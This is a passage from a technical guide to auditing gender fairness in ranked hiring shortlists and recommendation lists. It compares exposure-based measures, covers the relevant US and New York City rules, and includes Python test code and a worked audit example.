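A single shortlist this small is weak evidence. If the employer drew six names at random, it would get exactly two women only a third of the time, and one or none 41 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes informative when it is calculated from the combined selections for many similar vacancies. It is also harder to use for a database search, because nobody has applied and the result can depend on who counts as an applicant.

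New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses a similar ratio, the impact ratio, which the city's rules define as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the example, women's impact ratio is 0.47 under the one-at-top list and 1 under the many-lower list, where men's is 0.43. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. It sets no minimum ratio, so employers must publish a low ratio, but it isn't in itself a violation.

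For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If the tool ranks everyone by score, this amounts to counting who is in the top half. The result would then be the same whether 30 women held places 1 to 30 out of 100 or places 21 to 50.

#### Legal standing in December 2026

The four-fifths rule may soon change or disappear. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule. No report of a final withdrawal had appeared by early December.

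Withdrawal would remove the agencies' rule of thumb but would not change Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law's existing requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI. An employer that relies on the 80 per cent figure should check its status before each audit.

Local Law 144 appears to remain in force. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. Enforcement is also becoming more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a note from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect tougher action from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, and to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

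### Passing with the bare minimum

If a rule sets a minimum number of women for every prefix of the list, a site can't make up for a long run of men at the top by adding women further down. It also can't rely on one prominent woman once the list is long enough to require a second. A total can hide both practices, and a ratio of selection rates prevents only the reliance on one prominent woman.

The rule still allows lists that fall well below the target. In a list of 20 with a target of 30 per cent, women in places 7, 12 and 16 satisfy every uncorrected minimum, yet they hold only 15 per cent of the places and, with logarithmic weights, 12 per cent of the exposure. At the same target, a list of six men passes. The target would have to be about 32 per cent for the rule to require a woman in a list of six, and about 54 per cent in a list of three.

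This tolerance is reasonable for a single list, which may fall short by chance, but much less reasonable for a site that produces thousands. If five unrelated searches each return six men at the top, every list can pass, although random draws with a 0.3 chance of picking a woman would fill all 30 places with men only about once in 44,000 times. An auditor should therefore test the combined counts as well as each list.

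An organisation that wants a firm quota can set the minimum counts itself. It could require women to make up at least 30 per cent of every prefix, rounded down, which means one woman by place 4, two by place 7 and three by place 10. Both lists then pass up to six places and fail from eight on. This rule is stricter in short lists, but it no longer distinguishes a shortfall caused by chance from one caused by a biased ranking.

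A minimum-count rule suits an organisation that has already decided the minimum it will accept and needs software to enforce it on every list. The rule is also easier to explain to a recruiter than a divergence of 0.03, because a failed check shows which place needs a different candidate. A score is more useful for comparing two systems that both pass, or for tracking one that fails but is improving.

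Using such a rule to audit lists is also different from using it to change them. Title VII forbids American employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex, so they should take legal advice before letting software move candidates up to meet a minimum.

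## Testing a measure before relying on it

Two programs for the same fairness measure can give different scores, so the test should use the code and settings that will produce the published numbers. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* re-examined a method for recommending connections in social networks. The original paper defined its target by pairs of people, but the published code calculated it from individuals' groups. The NDKL code, which the original team supplied on request, also differed slightly from the formula. Running a few lists with known scores through a program can catch errors like these before anyone uses the results.

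### Scoring both lists at every length

This short Python program compares the two lists at every even length from 2 to 100, using the protected group's exposure with logarithmic weights:

```python
from math import log2

def score(ranking):                # 1 = protected, 0 = anyone else
    return sum(1 / log2(k + 1) for k, x in enumerate(ranking, 1) if x)

previous = None
for N in range(1, 51):
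    top = [1] + [0] * (2 * N - 1)
    lower = [0] * N + [1] * N
    gap = score(top) - score(lower)
    if abs(gap) < 1e-9:
        winner = "tie"
    else:
        winner = "one-at-top" if gap > 0 else "many-lower"
    if winner != previous:
        print(2 * N, winner, round(gap, 3))
    previous = winner
```

The code prints two lines, one for length 2 (one-at-top, 0.369) and one for length 6 (many-lower, −0.174). You can test another measure by replacing the `score` function with the program that calculates it. If lower scores are fairer, you also need to reverse the sign of the gap.

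The full test has five steps:

1. Write down which list has to win at each length in use, before running anything.
2. Run the program and save the gap for every N from 1 to 50.
3. Plot the gap against list length, with a line at zero, and mark every tie and every change of sign.
4. Compare the plot with the requirement at each length. A gap very close to zero is a warning even if the right list wins, because a small error in the weights could reverse it.
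5. Repeat with other settings, changing one at a time. Use the lowest and highest position weights that fit the reading data, every cut-off that the site's pages could justify, and every defensible target share.

Four sets of weights, three cut-offs and three targets make 36 combinations, or 1,800 comparisons, which a laptop finishes in seconds. A site with lists of more than 100 places needs a larger N, because the results of some measures reverse again further down the list.

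Li and colleagues follow a similar plan when they compare recommendation methods by inequality of exposure. They first choose the settings and groups, then score every method at each setting and check whether the order of the methods changes from one setting to another. Finally, they split the inequality into between-group and within-group parts.

### Lists between the two extremes

A measure can pass this test and still give odd results for ordinary lists. The table shows the protected group's exposure in three lists of ten candidates. The middle column is for a list with two protected candidates, in places 2 and 5.

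| Weight of place k | One-at-top | Places 2 and 5 | Many-lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log₂(k + 1) | 1.00 | 1.02 | **1.60** |
| 0.9^(k−1) | 1.00 | 1.56 | **2.42** |
| 0.8^(k−1) | 1.00 | **1.21** | 1.10 |
| 0.72^(k−1) | **1.00** | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 1/k | **1.00** | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With weights of 0.8^(k−1), the middle list, which has women in places 2 and 5, scores higher than both extremes, so comparing only the extremes doesn't show which list scores highest. With logarithmic weights, the middle list scores only 0.02 higher than the list with one woman at the top, whatever the list's length from five places up. Anyone who thinks the middle list is clearly better than the one-at-top list would be better served by a measure with a wider gap.

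There are only 1,024 ways to fill ten places with protected and other candidates, so a program can score them all. The people who wrote the requirement can then compare a dozen pairs of these rankings without seeing the scores. If they often disagree with the measure, either the measure or the written requirement leaves out something they care about.

### Signs of trouble

#### The winner changes with the cut-off

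With logarithmic weights and ten places, the list with one protected candidate at the top scores higher if the software counts only the first seven places. If it counts eight, the list with many lower down scores higher, by 1.005 to 1.000. Nobody knows how far down a list a site's users read well enough to choose between seven and eight, so an auditor who finds a reversal like this should report both results.

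#### The score falls when a protected candidate moves up

Under the property Schumacher and colleagues call monotonicity, a measure's score should rise when a protected candidate swaps places with a higher-ranked candidate who is no more relevant. The exposure measures have this property, but AWRF and the prefix measures do not.

AWRF can fall when a protected candidate moves up, even in a list that looks bad for the protected group. In the many-lower list of ten, women have 35 per cent of the exposure under logarithmic weights. If the target is 30 per cent, moving the highest woman from sixth place to fifth lowers AWRF from 0.998 to 0.997, although four men still rank above every woman.

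A related check is whether changes near the top affect the measure more than changes lower down. Schumacher and colleagues give an example in which men and women alternate in a list of six, with a man first, and women are 44 per cent of the population. Moving a woman from sixth place to fifth changes AWRF nearly six times as much as moving one from fourth to third. This is because the lower move brings women's exposure almost exactly to the target, while the higher move overshoots the target by about as much as exposure originally fell short.

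An organisation can check for both problems by swapping each neighbouring pair in which a protected candidate stands just below someone else, and recording how the score changes. A falling score may be acceptable if the organisation wants to limit excess exposure, but it should know that the score can fall when a protected candidate moves up.

#### One group is absent

A list of six men gives women an exposure of 0, so the ratio of women's total exposure to men's is 0 and its natural logarithm is minus infinity. If a list has no men, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Many programs avoid these problems by adding a small constant to both groups' exposure, but the constant then affects the result. For example, across ten lists of six people, nine with one woman at the top and five men below her and one with only men, the average logarithm is −1.33 if the constant is 0.01 and −1.79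 if it is 0.0001.

*Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) instead sets unfairness to 0 if either group is absent from the documents to be ranked. This makes sense if no women applied. But if an earlier stage of the software removed all the women, their exclusion makes the ranking count as perfectly fair. The simplest safeguard is to report separately how many lists are missing a group.

#### The average mixes lists of different lengths

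Schumacher and colleagues compared the two extreme orders in rankings of 20 to 500 people. They kept the protected group's share at 30 per cent, so any change in a score came from length alone. None of the measures they tested gave the same extreme scores at every length. Under rND and rKL, the score with the protected group last was lower in short rankings and stabilised as the rankings grew. Under rRD, that score varied irregularly, probably because some prefixes couldn't match the target exactly. AWRF rose with length for both orders, most steeply in the shorter rankings.

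The following scores are for the worst possible order, with all the women last, and use logarithmic weights:

| People ranked | Exposure difference | Exposure ratio | AWRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.163 | 0.59 | 0.991 |
| 100 | −0.077 | 0.67 | 0.994 |
| 500 | −0.038 | 0.75 | 0.997 |

Suppose a site ranks 20 people per search in January and puts every woman last. In February, half its rankings have 100 people, again with every woman last. The average exposure difference improves from −0.163 to −0.120, although women still get the worst places in every ranking.

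Averaging scores separately for each list length avoids mixing lists whose extreme scores differ. Another option is to compare each list with random orders of the same candidates and record the percentage of those orders that score lower. The worst order then gets 0 at every length. This comparison also helps when the protected group's share of the candidates varies between searches, because Schumacher and colleagues found that this variation shifts the extreme scores too.

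### How far the measures agree

Whether two measures agree depends heavily on the rankings used to compare them. Kuhlman and colleagues proved that several measures share a fairest point, then checked the proof on generated rankings in which the protected group made up 20, 50 or 80 per cent of candidates. They moved the group in stages from all at the bottom to all at the top and averaged ten runs at each stage. Four of the six measures followed the same pattern: rND, rKL, an exposure measure and a pairwise measure, which counts how often a protected candidate ranks above someone from the other group.

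The measures gave the worst case different scores. On a scale where 1 is the most unfair, putting a 20 per cent minority entirely at the bottom scored only about 0.5 on rND, rKL and the exposure measure, but 1 on the pairwise measure. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend the pairwise measure for evaluation, especially when the protected group is a minority. They advise against rRD, which became extremely large when the protected group had a total advantage.

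That recommendation suits full rankings but not retrieved lists. In the one-at-top list, the woman ranks above every man, and in the many-lower list, every woman ranks below every man. The measure ignores which group ranks higher, so both lists get the worst possible score at every length. A signed version always gives the one-at-top list the highest score and the many-lower list the lowest. Schumacher and colleagues use pairwise comparison only when the whole population appears in the ranking.

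Kuhlman and colleagues also offer a statistical test of their assumption that a group's advantage follows a steady pattern down the list. They tried it on expert rankings of American football quarterbacks, in which about 90 experts ranked the top ten each week and the players' two conferences were the groups. The data passed in ten of the fifteen weeks. A pass means only that the test found no clear departure from a steady pattern, which is more likely when there are few rankings. For data that fail, Kuhlman and colleagues suggest calculating all the measures and looking closely at unusual cases.

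Measures agree less on real systems. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, a July 2022 conference paper, Raj and Ekstrand compared measures on book recommendations, with authors grouped by gender, and on searches for scholarly articles, with authors grouped by their country's economic development. The measures often ranked the systems' fairness differently. AWRF and a score based on FA*IR's minimum counts agreed most consistently.

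Even that finding may not be stable. In their earlier preprint, Raj and Ekstrand found that the two measures that agreed most consistently were AWRF with a target of equal shares and expected exposure loss, which measures how far a system's average exposure is from an ideal based on relevance. The book test compared only four recommendation algorithms, which form six pairs. Reversing one pair changes Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between two orders, by a third of a point on a scale from −1 to 1.

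The 2022 paper also tested sensitivity to settings:

- **List length** made no difference for the article searches, but it affected the ratio measures and the FA*IR-based score for the books.
- **The type of weight curve**, at its default settings, mattered most for expected exposure loss and for the logarithm of the disparate impact ratio.
- **The probability of stopping** at each place affected almost every measure, and the disparate impact ratio most of all.

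An auditor who describes the weights as geometric should also state how fast they fall, because the rate can matter more than the type of curve.

Later work has found similar problems in other kinds of recommendation. Nguyen, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, tested four methods for recommending sets of books, songs or clothes, using six exposure measures. How fair a method appeared varied considerably with the measure. The groups were popular and unpopular products, so the measures may disagree to a different extent for job candidates.

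Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that some measures cannot be calculated for certain results, and that some have a best or worst score that no list can reach. AWRF has the second problem in short lists. With two places and a target of 0.3, women's share of the exposure can only be 0, 0.39, 0.61 or 1, so even the fairest possible list scores below 1.

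Missing data have received less attention. Researchers test ordinary search measures by deleting some of the data at random and checking whether the measure still ranks the search systems in the same order. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) reports no known earlier test of this kind for measures of fairness to individual items. An auditor can easily run a similar test on group measures by hiding some of the group labels and recalculating the score.

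### An audit of one shortlist

Suppose an employer has 50 qualified applicants for a post, 20 women and 30 men, and a structured assessment rates them all as equally suitable. Software picks ten and ranks them for a manager, who will interview four. Three of the ten are women, in places 4, 8 and 9.

Before anyone calculates a score, the employer writes down three conditions. In the top ten places, a list with many women lower down must score higher than a list with one woman at the top, because the manager will interview several people. Moving a woman up must never lower the score. Someone must review the list if women's share of the exposure is below 30 per cent, which is ten points less than their share of the applicants.

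In 600 earlier searches that each listed ten names, the rate at which managers opened the CV at position k fits a weight of 0.85^(k−1). The plausible range for the 0.85 is 0.83 to 0.87. Throughout that range, the list with many protected candidates lower down scores better over ten places than the list with one at the top. It would score worse only if the figure were below about 0.79.

The employer runs four measures on the two test lists, with a target of 0.4. The first two use the fitted weights, NDKL uses its own logarithmic weights, and the minimum-count score uses no weights.

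| Measure | One-at-top | Many-lower | Required list wins? | Can moving a woman up worsen the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's exposure share minus target | −0.21 | −0.09 | yes | no |
| AWRF | 0.960 | 0.993 | yes | yes |
| NDKL (lower is fairer) | 0.40 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| Minimum-count score, uncorrected | 0.046 | 0.078 | yes | no |

The first and last measures meet the conditions. The employer chooses the first because the review threshold is a share of exposure.

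The three women have weights of 0.61, 0.32 and 0.27, which add up to 1.21 out of a total of 5.35. They therefore receive 22.5 per cent of the exposure, 17.5 percentage points below the target. Ten of those points are due to women holding only three of the ten places, and the other 7.5 are due to where they are ranked.

Women's share stays between 21 and 24 per cent across the plausible range of weights, and is 23 per cent with logarithmic weights, so the list needs a review whichever of these weights the employer uses. A missing gender label would change the result much more. If the software had no gender recorded for the person in second place, women's share could be anywhere from 23 to 38 per cent, and the employer couldn't tell whether the list met the threshold.

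There are 120 ways to place three women among ten people, and 19 of them give the women no more exposure than this list does. Ten names drawn at random from the 50 applicants would include three or fewer women 36 per cent of the time. Chance could therefore produce a list like this, so the list alone is not evidence that the software is biased, although it still falls below the employer's threshold.

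The employer decides to shuffle the ten names before the manager sees them. Since all ten are equally suitable, the manager loses nothing, and nobody moves because of their sex. Women's expected share rises to 30 per cent. Shuffling can't raise it further, because only three of the ten are women.

The employer then looks at the last 100 shortlists of ten with three women, again for posts where all the candidates were equally suitable. If the order were random, women's share would typically differ from 30 per cent by about 7 points on a single list, but the average over 100 independent lists would differ by only about 0.7. If the actual average is 26 per cent, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the employer stops using the software's order for equally rated candidates. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest if the same people appear on many of the lists. To check whether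 the software also picks too few women, the employer needs the combined counts from all the shortlists, not just those with three women.

### What to publish with the score

"Women's exposure gap: −0.175" means little without the settings behind it. For this audit, the employer should publish at least the following:

| Item | In this audit |
|---|---|
| Formula and direction | Women's exposure share minus the target; 0 is on target and a negative number means too little exposure |
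| Position weights | 0.85^(k−1), or 1.00, 0.85, 0.72 and so on down to 0.23; fitted to 600 searches, with a range of 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Cut-off | None; all ten places count |
| Target share | 0.40, because 20 of the 50 qualified applicants are women |
| List length | Ten |
| Crossover lengths | One-at-top wins at 2 places and from 22 up; many-lower wins from 4 to 20 |
| Missing data | No missing gender labels; neither group absent |
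| Number of lists | One, with a typical chance variation of 0.07 |

The weights should appear as numbers, because parameter names are unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues call the parameter in their geometric formula "patience", but it is the chance of stopping, so a higher value describes a less patient reader. Stating that second place has a weight of 0.85 avoids this confusion.

Crossover lengths need a range too. In this audit, the one-at-top list wins again from a length of 18 if each place has 0.83 times the weight of the place above, and from 28 if the factor is 0.87. This difference doesn't affect a ten-name shortlist, but it would matter to anyone who reused the measure for twenty-name search pages.

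A study should state the value of its fairness target and what that value is based on. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* states the basis of its target and the distance it uses in AWRF. Studies that multiply fairness by relevance to get one score, as this one does, should publish the two parts separately. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* warns that a ranking system can have a high overall quality score while consistently placing one group lower.

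An organisation that tracks its scores over time should also keep the code, the test lists and the original rankings. If a new page design changes how people read, the organisation can score the old rankings with both the old and new weights to see how much of any change in the published score comes from the new weights and how much from the rankings.
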